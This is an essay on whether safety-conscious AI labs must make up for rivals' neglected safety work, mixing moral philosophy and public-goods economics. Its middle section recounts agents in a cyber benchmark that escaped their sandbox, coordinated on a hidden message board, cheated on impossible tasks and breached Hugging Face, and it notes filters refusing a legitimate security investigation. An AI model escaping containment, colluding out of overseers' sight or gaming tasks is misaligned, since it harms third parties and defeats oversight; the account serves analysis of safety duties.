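Two labs that will each take precautions only if the other does can wait for each other forever. Suppose each gets a payoff of 3 if both take precautions and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. Each lab does best by copying the other, so if both take precautions or both refuse, neither will want to change course alone. A lab that thinks the other will take precautions with probability p can expect 3p from taking them and 1 + p from refusing, so it should take them if p is greater than one half.

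When each lab's promises depend on what its rival does, a little evidence about the rival can change what both labs do. Anthropic partly accepts this, saying that its conditional promises may help prevent a race to the bottom if developers invest in showing that they are being careful. But a lab cannot easily see what happens inside a competitor and has reason to doubt the competitor's own account, so somebody independent has to check.

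### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators about as much access as employees have, so that they can examine risks from inside. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's own commitment to do this as voluntary and unilateral. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

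Both companies have since acted, to different degrees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by 15 October the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which draws on Reuters reporting, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

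Anthropic gives other evaluators less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on.

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needed. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is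 unfavourable.

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. These details come from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI.

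In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi, a more sympathetic critic, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards full access.

Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, which is evidence that restraint by one company is not always futile. It is less clear how much Anthropic's example influenced what OpenAI did next. Later in September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its pilot as a way of keeping that promise and did not mention Altman's pledge.

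Amodei believes that examples like this have a wide effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, which he has an obvious interest in believing in. He also admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

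*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses an exchange between Nathan Calvin and Amodei. Calvin lists the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to stop or slow down among the reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, including the delay of a model called Mythos and support for export controls. The two lists are compatible, because a company can make real sacrifices in some areas while declining to promise the largest one.

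A lab also gives up much less by allowing outside evaluation than by pausing, so Anthropic's willingness to go first on evaluation does not show that it would be first to pause. It does bear on what the company owes now. METR can find dangers in Anthropic's models whether or not OpenAI gives its assessors the same access, so OpenAI's narrower terms give Anthropic no reason to reduce METR's access. If Anthropic did reduce it, OpenAI could do less and still match Anthropic.

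## Whether unfairness to the helper weakens the duty

Someone who has already done her fair share may ask whether the unfairness of doing more gives her a reason to stop. But a lab that drops its precautions because its rivals have dropped theirs has to justify doing less than its share.

Murphy, Horton, Karnein and Finley all think something has gone wrong when a complier ends up doing a defaulter's work. Murphy's compliance condition limits the duty for this reason. Horton treats the unfairness as a reason against the duty that grows with the extra burden and can be outweighed. Karnein and Finley think it only gives the complier a complaint against the defaulters.

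These answers differ in the case of Jane and John. Each could save one of two drowning children with little sacrifice, but John refuses. If unfairness were an absolute limit, Jane would be allowed to let the second child drown. Horton finds this very hard to believe, and he thinks such cases have led many people to conclude that fair shares have no bearing on beneficence. He thinks that conclusion goes too far. The second rescue requires little sacrifice from Jane, so the unfairness to her is slight and the child's life easily outweighs it. If it required a great sacrifice, her objection would be stronger and might justify refusing, even with a life at stake.

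Horton gives no formula, but we can use invented numbers to show how the answers differ. Suppose that nobody has to bear more than 60 units of cost to rescue a stranger, that Jane's first rescue cost her almost nothing, and that unfairness counts for as much as the extra cost itself. On Horton's view, a second rescue that costs her 25 units then counts as 50 against the duty, and one that costs her 45 counts as 90.

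| Cost to Jane of the second rescue | Unfairness as an absolute limit | Unfairness as a growing weight | Unfairness as a complaint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May leave | Must go back | Must go back |
| 25 | May leave | Must go back | Must go back |
| 45 | May leave | May leave | Must go back |
| 70 | May leave | May leave | May leave |

If a fallen tree had kept John away, Horton would give the answers in the last column, so his view is a version of the intermediate position that Tadros criticises.

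### Whether the demand itself is unfair

Horton's weighing depends on the claim that the demand on Jane is unfair in the ordinary sense. Murphy denies this, arguing that the optimizing principle makes the same demand of everyone, a point he credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit. If Jane had walked off, the principle would have required John to go back for the second child. Murphy thinks the principle would be unfair in the ordinary sense if, for example, it required some people but not others to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone complied.

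In his 1993 article, Murphy concluded without qualification that nobody can call the principle unfair. In his later book, he thinks the word is defensible because the objection to the principle is connected with fairness at important points, but he still denies that this is the word's standard sense.

Horton replies with the case of the warden who breaks his agreement with a prisoner, Jake, and with all the other prisoners too. Horton calls the rule that people must keep agreements a material principle of fairness, meaning one about what people must do or receive, unlike the formal requirement to treat like cases alike. He thinks the equitable division of a common burden is another material principle, so a rule that gives John's share to Jane is unfair even if it would treat everyone else equally.

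Horton is right that treating everybody alike is not enough for fairness. But the warden both made the agreement and broke it, while at the pond John upset the fair division. In a prison example closer to the pond case, Jake and another man would each carry water to half of the sick inmates until the other man stopped. Jake could complain that it is unfair to leave him with all the carrying, but his complaint would be against the man who stopped. It would be odd to direct it at the rule that sick people must have water. This supports Finley, who blames the defaulters and not the principle. Horton could still say that the other man's conduct reduces how much Jake is required to bear for the inmates.

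Murphy doubts that much depends on the word "unfair". Horton thinks it may matter a good deal, because considerations of fairness are ordinarily stronger in some situations than in others, so it would be strange to base an absolute limit on them. If Murphy's objection is not about fairness, he avoids this criticism but needs another reason why the limit should hold whatever is at stake. He means his view of beneficence as a joint project to provide that reason, but Kugelberg and Stemplowska doubt that it can. They agree that moral requirements should be fair, but they find it hard to defend a general principle that fairness between helpers limits what beneficence requires of them.

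### A limit that gives way

Moen (2022), in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, draws on Rawls's theory of justice to reach a position close to Horton's. Moen uses a model of a just society where everyone complies to identify the basic rights, liberties and opportunities each person would have. Moen argues that institutions normally may not take these away from people who comply to make up for people who don't, because society is supposed to benefit everyone who cooperates, and because citizens are unlikely to keep supporting institutions that demand great sacrifices of them.

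Moen thinks this protection has limits, and he explains why with a case from Elizabeth Ashford. Two boats come upon a group of struggling swimmers, each with enough life jackets for all of them. One boat leaves without helping anybody. A strict fairness limit would allow the other crew to save half the swimmers and leave. Ashford objects that people must be able to publicly justify a moral principle to everybody who would have to accept it, including the swimmers. She thinks the remaining crew must save them all, at least when the burden on the crew is small. Moen agrees that the protection gives way when a minor burden brings others a considerable benefit, but he thinks fairness can decide the matter when the burdens and benefits are closer to balanced.

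Moen also reports an argument by the Kantian philosopher Tamar Schapiro that does not depend on how burdensome compliance is. Schapiro thinks a person's obligation to comply weakens when others use her compliance for their own private ends, because she then becomes their tool. The obligation does not weaken merely because their conduct makes her compliance less effective.

Schapiro's argument does not fit the pond case well. John may have stayed dry because he was counting on Jane, but when she goes back she is serving the child's ends, and John's comfort is a side effect. The argument has more force where taking up the slack mainly benefits the defaulter. If a company neglects safety research to sell its products sooner and relies on a careful rival to publish the results it needs, the rival may reasonably ask whose purposes its extra work serves. The answer would still depend on how much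 that work protects everyone else.

### Murphy on emergencies

Readers disagree about whether Murphy would let Jane leave. Horton cites pages 127 to 133 of *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* for the claim that she need not save the second child, and Finley likewise says Murphy keeps to his limit "even in drowning-child cases". Kugelberg and Stemplowska say Murphy thinks his principle may not apply in some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones.

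These readings conflict less than they seem to, because what the principle implies for Jane is a separate question from whether it governs her case. Murphy concedes that his principle clashes with common sense about rescues, which he would not need to do if it always required Jane to go back. So Horton is right about what the principle implies when the pond is considered by itself. But the principle "may not apply" to some emergencies, so Murphy is not committed to saying that Jane does nothing wrong, and Horton's flat statement that he says so is probably too strong.

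Neither reading makes the absolute limit easy to defend. *Give Till It Hurts?* retells a case of Arneson's in which a hundred people are drowning while Mel and ninety-nine others stand beside a hundred life-preservers. If the ninety-nine do nothing, Mel's share is one throw, and nobody may ask more of him, then he may throw one life-preserver and let ninety-nine people drown, though the life-preservers that would save them are beside him.

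An exception for special emergencies would handle Mel's case, but Murphy would have to explain why it ends when emergencies recur. If Jane passed the pond every Monday, found two children in it each time, and John always refused to help, Murphy could say that covering for him every week would add up to a large sacrifice, which the limit exists to prevent. That is a sensible reason, but the total sacrifice would still be small on the second Monday. Horton's view handles the case better because Jane's objection starts out very weak and grows as the extra rescues use up more of her time and strength.

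A commenter on *fair shares and others responsibilities* raises the harder case of German citizens during the Holocaust. Most people think they had to make at least some sacrifice to help prevent it. But if everyone had complied with morality, there would have been no murders to prevent, and citizens would have had to sacrifice almost nothing. Murphy's limit therefore seems to require nothing of a citizen who could have hidden a neighbour. Murphy could reply that only the compliance of other potential helpers counts, and that the killers' conduct is part of the circumstances. This reply seems right, but it depends on a distinction between people who cause a harm and people who fail to prevent it. Murphy's principle does not draw that distinction, because it gives everyone the same aim of making people's lives go better.

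### When to fix a share

A fixed share has to be fixed at a particular time, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska think any choice of time is arbitrary when helpers reach the pond seconds apart. They suggest that Murphy's own method would work better without a fixed time. If a member's duty is to do her fair part of what the group must do, her share can be recalculated whenever somebody defaults. When five of ten adults leave ten drowning children, each of the other five owes two rescues.

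A defender of fixed shares could answer that only certain events change what each person owes, so nobody has to choose a moment at which to calculate the shares. Suppose twelve children are in the water and three adults are on the shore, so each adult owes four rescues. A fourth adult arrives, and the share falls to three. If he breaks his ankle before he can help, it goes back up to four. If he looks at the water and goes home, it stays at three, and three children are left without a rescuer.

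This removes the arbitrary moment, but the view now depends entirely on the claim that a refusal should not count in the way a broken ankle does, which was already the point in dispute. So the starting-time problem does not refute a fixed share, but the answer to it does not support one either.

The answer also works best for tasks with a clear beginning and end, which neither world poverty relief nor AI safety research has. If shares count only what people do from now on, as Murphy's do, ten years of taking up the slack don't entitle anyone to do less afterwards. If they count everything since the task began, someone has to decide when it began, and a newcomer may start out owing a lot or nothing, depending on the date chosen.

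The other problem for fixed shares arises when one adult saves all ten children without noticeable cost to herself, because the other nine adults then seem to owe rescues they can no longer make. Murphy can reply that a duty can shrink when others do more without growing when they do less. He can also reply that the nine never owed a rescue at this pond, only a certain amount of sacrifice, which they can now make to help somebody else.

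Miller cannot say this, since his shares are parts of a particular rescue, but he can say that the group's duty has ended because its members owed it to the children, who are now safe. Even then, the others may still owe part of their fixed shares. Suppose the woman ruined a £200 coat while saving all ten children. Fairness would have each of the ten adults bear £20 of that loss, so the other nine would owe her £180 in total, although no child still needed their help. The problem looks worse for fixed shares than it is because the woman loses nothing in the original case.

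### Whether the duty encourages default

Cohen worried that if people know others have a duty to take up the slack, they will be tempted to default, since each can tell himself that "the ultimate outcome would be the same" if he left his part to more conscientious people.

Finley's distinction between what people ought to do and what they will do weakens this argument. A man who sees many people defaulting has little reason to be sure that compliers will cover the shortfall, even though they ought to. Even if he is sure, Finley still holds him responsible for his own share.

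That last reply may be less secure than it looks. Moen suggests that the crew who left the swimmers might be less blameworthy if they reasonably expected the other boat to save everyone. If he is right, defaulting is a lesser wrong when others can be relied on to take up the slack, and a person who wants to default can tell himself this. Moen still thinks the crew acted impermissibly, because they left the other crew with an unfair share of the work. He would also allow the law to punish them more harshly than a crew that rescued half the swimmers and stopped.

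Finley also cites Michael Ridge's argument against Cohen's claim about incentives. Ridge's proposal to leave part of the slack with the people in need suggests one way to resist the temptation to default. If the victims always suffer some of the harm, a defaulter cannot tell himself that the outcome will be the same whether or not he does his share. But then the victims suffer in order to deter him, and Finley's objection to the proposal still stands.

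Cohen's claim is about how people behave, and a simple calculation shows how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose a hundred children are drowning and a hundred adults are present. If nobody has to do more than a fair share, sixty adults save one child each. Now suppose compliers must make two rescues if necessary, and knowing this tempts fifteen of the sixty to default. The remaining forty-five save ninety children. The duty to take up the slack saves fewer children only if fewer than thirty people comply, or if many compliers save one child and then stop.

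Experiments could measure both effects. Researchers could give groups a shared task, tell some groups that other members will cover any shortfall, tell the rest that nobody will, and compare how much people contribute. They would need to repeat the task many times, since a small rise in default on each occasion could wear down the compliers over years.

Evidence from actual rescues is harder to interpret. Other members of the European Union seemed to accept that they ought to share the burden of Italy's rescue programme in the Mediterranean. Researchers could check whether those states spent less on rescue while Italian ships were doing most of the rescuing, and more once Italy stopped. Higher spending afterwards would give Cohen some support, but they would also have to count the people who drowned in the meantime. For AI developers, researchers could compare what a company spends on shared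 safety research before and after a rival starts to publish more of it. A fall in spending would not prove that the company had defaulted, since the rival may have done the work that was needed.

None of this evidence would show that Jane may leave the child, because John has already gone and she can save the child before he hears about it. Cohen's argument is relevant to whether a society should teach people to expect slack-taking, and perhaps to what Jane should do if John will be at the pond again next week.

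### Cases that could decide the matter

The pond case does not settle the disagreement between Horton and Karnein, because both hold that Jane must go back when the rescue demands little of her. They disagree about cases in which the need is smaller or the burden on the helper much greater. Cases of smaller need seem to favour Horton, though not decisively. Stemplowska doubts that a lecturer must mark exams that a colleague has neglected, yet many people would expect the lecturer to help if the colleague were in hospital. The unfairness may explain the difference, but refusing might also be justified simply because the students can wait a few days for their marks and a refusal puts pressure on a colleague who can still do the work.

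A better test would remove the chance to apply pressure. Suppose two elderly strangers have a minute to catch the last train, and each has a bag too heavy to carry. Jane and John could take one each if John helped, but he doesn't. In one version his arm is broken, and in the other he would rather finish his coffee. Jane carries the first bag and has just enough time to run back for the second. If she has a duty to do so only when John's arm is broken, unfairness counts against the duty and Karnein is wrong. Many people will feel a little freer to refuse when John is lazy. Some of that feeling is probably annoyance with John, though, and the stranger left on the platform did nothing to cause it.

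The other test is a case of serious harm to the helper. Suppose that saving the second child would leave Jane partly deaf, and that she would still have to do it if a tree had pinned John to the ground. Horton must say that at some level of harm John's refusal releases her, so that a child dies whom she would otherwise have had to save. He also needs to explain how fast the unfairness gains weight as the harm increases, because otherwise a helper cannot tell where her duty ends. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think such cases will be rare, because a duty to aid exists only when the need is weighty and the harm to the helper is small enough, and unfairness is then unlikely to block it.

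Murphy has to accept more than Horton does. He must either let Mel stop after one throw or make exceptions for emergencies. If he makes exceptions, he must justify them without undermining his reason for the limit, since the ninety-nine treat Mel just as badly in an emergency as at any other time.

The uncomfortable cases for Karnein and Finley are those in which the need never ends. If unfairness never counts against the duty, defaulters can leave a conscientious person doing as much as anyone could ask of her, year after year, with only a complaint against them that they may ignore. Finley allows that the strain of extra burdens may excuse her from carrying all of them, but she would have the same excuse if the others had failed to help because they were ill. On their view, only the ordinary limit on how much a person must sacrifice protects her, so it matters a great deal where that limit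 lies.

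## Which neglected safety work another lab can supply

Philosophers can argue about whether Jane must save the second child because she can do it as easily as John could have. If the child needed a transfusion and only John's blood matched, Jane could plead with John, but she could not have a duty to supply the blood herself. Some neglected AI safety work is like the first case, because another lab can do it, and some is like the second, because only the lab that neglected it can. The dispute about slack-taking matters to a careful lab only where that lab could do the work its rival left undone.

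Safety work can be divided into three classes. Own-system safety, such as containing a model during tests, falls under the duty not to harm, so a lab owes it whatever its rivals do. Shared safety goods include test methods, monitoring tools, research and incident reports. Restraint includes delaying a release or stopping a training run.

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether and how this idea helps with the risks of advanced AI. A published test method fits the description well. But whether a lab can make up for a rival's neglect of a public good depends on how their contributions combine.

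### The sum, the largest and the smallest

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the largest contribution counts (the best-shot rule) and sometimes only the smallest (the weakest-link rule). In the formulas below, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the efforts of three labs, and X is the amount of the good that everybody gets. The first lab raises its effort from 8 to 10 because the third has done nothing.

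| Rule | Formula | X with efforts 8, 3, 0 | X with efforts 10, 3, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 11 | 13 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | 10 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 0 | 0 |

Whether one lab can make up for another's neglect depends on how their contributions combine. Under the sum rule, contributions add up, as donations to a relief fund do. Under the best-shot rule, the best contribution matters most. If several labs publish ways of detecting the same dangerous ability, for example, everyone can use the best one and the others add little. Under the weakest-link rule, the lowest contribution sets the result, as the slowest ship sets the speed of a convoy that stays together. A lab can therefore take up the slack under the first two rules but not under the third, where, as Hirshleifer says, each contributor has a veto.

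Even under the best-shot rule, a lab adds something only if it beats the best effort so far. If that effort is 8 and a second lab raises its own from 3 to 7, the level of the good stays at 8, and the second lab would have done better to give the money to the first. Theory also predicts the most free riding under this rule, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports strong experimental support for the prediction. Rivals therefore have the most reason to free ride on the goods that one lab can most easily supply.

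Under the weakest-link rule, extra effort by the first lab doesn't raise X because it stays with the first lab. If that lab could give one of its 8 units to the third, the efforts would be 7, 3 and 1, and X would rise from 0 to 1. But the third lab would have to accept the help and use it.

Many real cases lie between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) studies "weaker link" and "better shot" goods, of which Hirshleifer's two rules are the extreme forms. The safety of labs' own systems often resembles a weaker-link good. Suppose a careful lab has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, a second lab 3 per cent and a third 20 per cent, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.80), or about 23.2 per cent. Eliminating the careful lab's risk would reduce this only to 22.4 per cent, while halving the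 third lab's risk would reduce it to 13.6 per cent.

The careful lab's precautions do some good here, so this is not a pure weakest-link case. But the lab can remove only its own risk, which is just one percentage point. So even when every contribution counts, a lab can take up the slack only if it can contribute more than its own part.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet.

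In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how this containment failed. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service. An alert the next day led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

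By the next day agents had reached the internet again. They found working access tokens, which serve as passwords, that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on its servers and copy private source code. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after the breach.

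### What only OpenAI could do

No other lab could have changed the network settings of OpenAI's sandbox, removed the login that many of its agents shared, or stopped the test on 27 June. That is true whether OpenAI's mistakes were wrongful or merely unlucky. OpenAI owed Hugging Face these precautions in full.

The failure to monitor the agents properly is more instructive because a published method existed. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how its staff used simple methods to monitor AI systems' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and caught the systems cheating on tests. OpenAI also had its own monitoring programme, but had concentrated it on agents that write code for its staff, not on research tests like this one. Another lab could have spent millions improving the method without changing where OpenAI used it.

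OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company was judging its own system, and it already knew what to look for. Staff can also receive a warning and let a test continue, as happened with the alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within thirty minutes that an alert is false, and this rule may be as important as the monitoring.

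The problem extends beyond one company. METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Each company has its own containment to repair, and Anthropic could not fulfill OpenAI's duty by repairing its own more thoroughly.

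### What a rival could have supplied

Outsiders could have examined some of the conditions that led to the breach, most clearly the benchmark. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR thinks that many of them were impossible, and that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

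Any lab with enough skilled staff could have checked the unsolved tasks and published a list of those to remove. This work follows the sum rule, since one lab can check the tasks that another has skipped. If OpenAI had used such a list, the agents might never have looked for a way out. The list would not have removed the underlying tendency, though, because OpenAI's models had also cheated and probed their surroundings during training. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter wants researchers to retire the benchmark immediately.

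A rival's security team could also have looked for flaws in Artifactory, which other companies use, and reported them to its developer, JFrog. Everyone who installed the repaired version would have been safer. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July, so a company that fails to contain its own systems can still make others safer. But the agents got past the rebuilt service within two days by another route. A sandbox is itself a weakest-link problem because agents need only one unguarded exit to escape, so to contain them a rival would have had to find every flaw they could use.

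The exposed tokens were perhaps the easiest thing to fix. On 10 July an agent found fourteen of them in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Anyone could have searched for them earlier and warned their owners, though other tokens were exposed elsewhere.

A rival's spending could therefore have removed some of the steps that led to the breach. But to prevent it reliably, the rival would have had to guess in advance which tasks, flaws and tokens would matter, while OpenAI only had to stop the test. This makes it hard to argue that another lab ought to have prevented this particular breach, but there is a better case that labs should check shared benchmarks and common software, because the same work protects many companies against many accidents.

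Others had more scope to limit the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and then wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried leading models sold through online services, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers because the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) names the developer as Z.ai, a Chinese company.

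Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days and showed which credentials the attackers had touched. By the time OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about credentials its agents had taken, Hugging Face had replaced two of them. It is unclear how much harm the analysis prevented, since the agents had lost access to the servers on 13 July. Still, Z.ai's model helped Hugging Face without OpenAI having to agree to anything. The companies whose filters hindered the analysis could have offered similar help by giving verified security teams a version of their models that would do the work.

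In this case, another lab cannot perform OpenAI's duty not to harm Hugging Face, but it can help Hugging Face once the harm has begun. That help is a matter of beneficence, and the arguments about the pond apply to it.

### Reports that need a rival's permission

Some shared safety goods can't be supplied by every lab. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the breach over six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credit from OpenAI. A rival lab could easily have covered that expense, but it could not have supplied the records of about 1,300 agents that the investigation depended on.

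OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the investigation. It set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the findings. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The investigators could not run the model that had done most of the damage. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought the team was far too small and its task far too narrow, and another said the result was not independent at all. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was very forthcoming and twice invited the team back to examine more data.

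A careful lab can publish full accounts of its own failures, and other companies may learn from them. These accounts cannot replace the ones a rival withholds, because the missing information is about the rival. The lab can also fund investigators who will be ready when a company lets them in, or support rules that would require companies to admit them. METR wants companies to log incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

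### Restraint

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and of the models derived from it. OpenAI had never meant to release that model, but stopping was still restraint because it meant giving up ongoing research. OpenAI stopped the work to protect people from its own system, so the duty not to harm required at least some step of this kind. No other company could have stopped the model on its behalf.

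A lab can also delay a model to give everyone more time to prepare, for example when the model is so good at breaking into computers that other companies need to strengthen their defences first. Suppose three labs could release such a model today, and they delay by 8, 3 and 0 months. The world gets no extra time because the third lab releases at once, and it would still get none if the first lab delayed by 10 months instead. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, with months of delay in place of effort.

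The result changes if one lab is ahead. Let aᵢ be the number of months before lab i could release the model and dᵢ the number of months it then waits. The first such model appears after T months, where:

T = min(aᵢ + dᵢ)

Suppose the leading lab is ready now, the other two will be ready in five and six months, and neither will wait. If the leader waits four months, the world gains four months, but if it waits eight, the world gains only five. A lab acting alone can gain at most as much time as the length of its lead, which gives some support to Anthropic's decision to make one of its promises to delay depend on having a significant lead.

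A longer delay may still do some good. Three companies selling a dangerous model may be worse than two, for instance because criminals have a third company to steal it from. But that benefit comes from the lab's own restraint and does not replace the restraint its rivals failed to show. A careful lab can make up for their impatience only indirectly, such as by helping possible victims strengthen their defences before the rivals' models arrive.

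### Tools that defaulters do not use

When a lab publishes a monitoring tool, the best-shot rule governs how good the tool is, but each company decides whether to use it. If t is the quality of the best available tool and uᵢ is how fully lab i uses it, we can write the protection that lab i gets, on the same scale, as:

Pᵢ = min(t, uᵢ)

With t = 8 and uᵢ = 0, the protection is 0, and it stays 0 if the tool is improved to t = 10. Making the tool was a best-shot problem, but protecting people with it is now a weakest-link problem.

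Suppose three labs add 1, 2 and 6 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, 9 in all, and a new tool would halve the risk from any lab that used it. If all three used it, the total would fall to 4.5. If only the first two did, it would fall to 7.5, and even a perfect tool that removed all the risk from those two labs would bring it down only to 6. So the careful lab should spend its next million on getting the third lab to use the original tool, if it has any way of doing so.

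The careful lab's options depend on why the rival has not adopted the tool. If the tool needs too much computing power, the lab can reduce the amount it needs. If it does not fit the rival's systems, engineers can write a version that does. If the rival is unwilling to let a competitor's software into its training systems, a nonprofit such as METR may be a better publisher. But if the rival does not want anything that might interrupt its work, better engineering will not help, and only the rival or somebody with power over it can supply what is missing.

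If a rival won't use a safety tool that a careful lab has published, the lab has no duty to keep improving it for the rival's sake. Even Singer's strong principle requires people to give things up only when doing so would prevent something bad. The lab may still owe the work to others who would benefit, such as the customers of companies that do use the tool. If the rival's model then hurts somebody, the victim can blame the rival for leaving a good tool unused, but cannot fairly blame the lab that published it.

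A company that refuses a safety tool today may still adopt it later. After the breach, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. Help that arrives next year is no use to a drowning child, but a published tool remains available, and a company may want it badly after its first serious accident. A lab deciding whether to make a tool should therefore count the chance of later use, but not the full benefit of every company installing it at once. Earlier research showing that monitoring could catch cheating was useful even though, in July, OpenAI was not using monitoring where it was most needed.

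### Facts that would settle the matter

Whether a lab can have a duty to take up the slack on a particular piece of work depends on facts it can often discover. It needs to know whether it can do the work without the defaulter's systems, records or consent. It also needs to know who would have to use the result before it protected anyone, and whether they would. How contributions combine matters too, as does how the lab's effort compares with the best and the worst, since under the best-shot rule only the best effort counts. Finally, the lab needs to know whether anyone is already doing the work and whether the result could arrive in time.

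Checking ExploitGym for impossible tasks does well on most of these points. Outsiders can do it, each task checked adds to the total, and every company that runs the benchmark could use the list. The main open question is whether a particular company would drop the bad tasks. A lab can't monitor a rival's training runs unless the rival lets it in. It doesn't need a careless rival's permission to release a model that security teams can run on their own computers, but it would have to ask whether attackers would gain more from the model than defenders. Hugging Face's experience cannot settle that question.

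The hardest fact to establish is usually whether a rival already uses a tool, and on which of its systems. In 2025, an outsider who knew that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning could easily have assumed that the monitoring covered tests like the one that went wrong. An independent evaluator working inside a company could check this and publish the answer without revealing how the company's models work.

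## Whether competing labs share a duty, and how large each share is

A careful lab that checks a benchmark for impossible tasks takes up its rivals' slack only if the rivals ought to have done some of the checking. The ten adults at the pond shared one task and had an obvious way to divide it. AI companies are competitors, and no authority has given them a joint task or assigned their shares.

### Groups that cannot act

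The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, argues that in many groups nobody can take up anyone else's slack. She begins with the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand jet into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, which killed 257 people. The commission of inquiry blamed the airline's procedures more than the people who had made the mistake. Collins compares this with climate change, in which millions of people each do almost no damage by driving and flying but together do a great deal. In both cases a group has caused harm that somebody should put right, though perhaps no member has done enough wrong to owe the remedy. She calls this a collective duty gap.

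The airline differs from the polluters because it is what philosophers call a group agent. It has its own procedure for making decisions, separate from those of its staff, and the polluters have no such procedure. A duty is a duty to do something, and only agents can do things, so Collins concludes that polluters as a group have no duty to prevent climate change. Without a group duty, there are no shares to divide, and no polluter can take on another's. She calls talk of slack-taking in such groups a category error. Slack-taking makes sense inside an airline, where people's jobs settle who should do what and one employee can do work that another has neglected.

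On Collins's view, a lab that shares no common task with its competitors, and so has no slack to take up, may still have to do more. Each member of a group that is not an agent ought to do whatever would be valuable enough, as long as it does not ask more of her than morality can demand. The tenth adult at the pond might therefore have to make all ten rescues, simply as her own duty.

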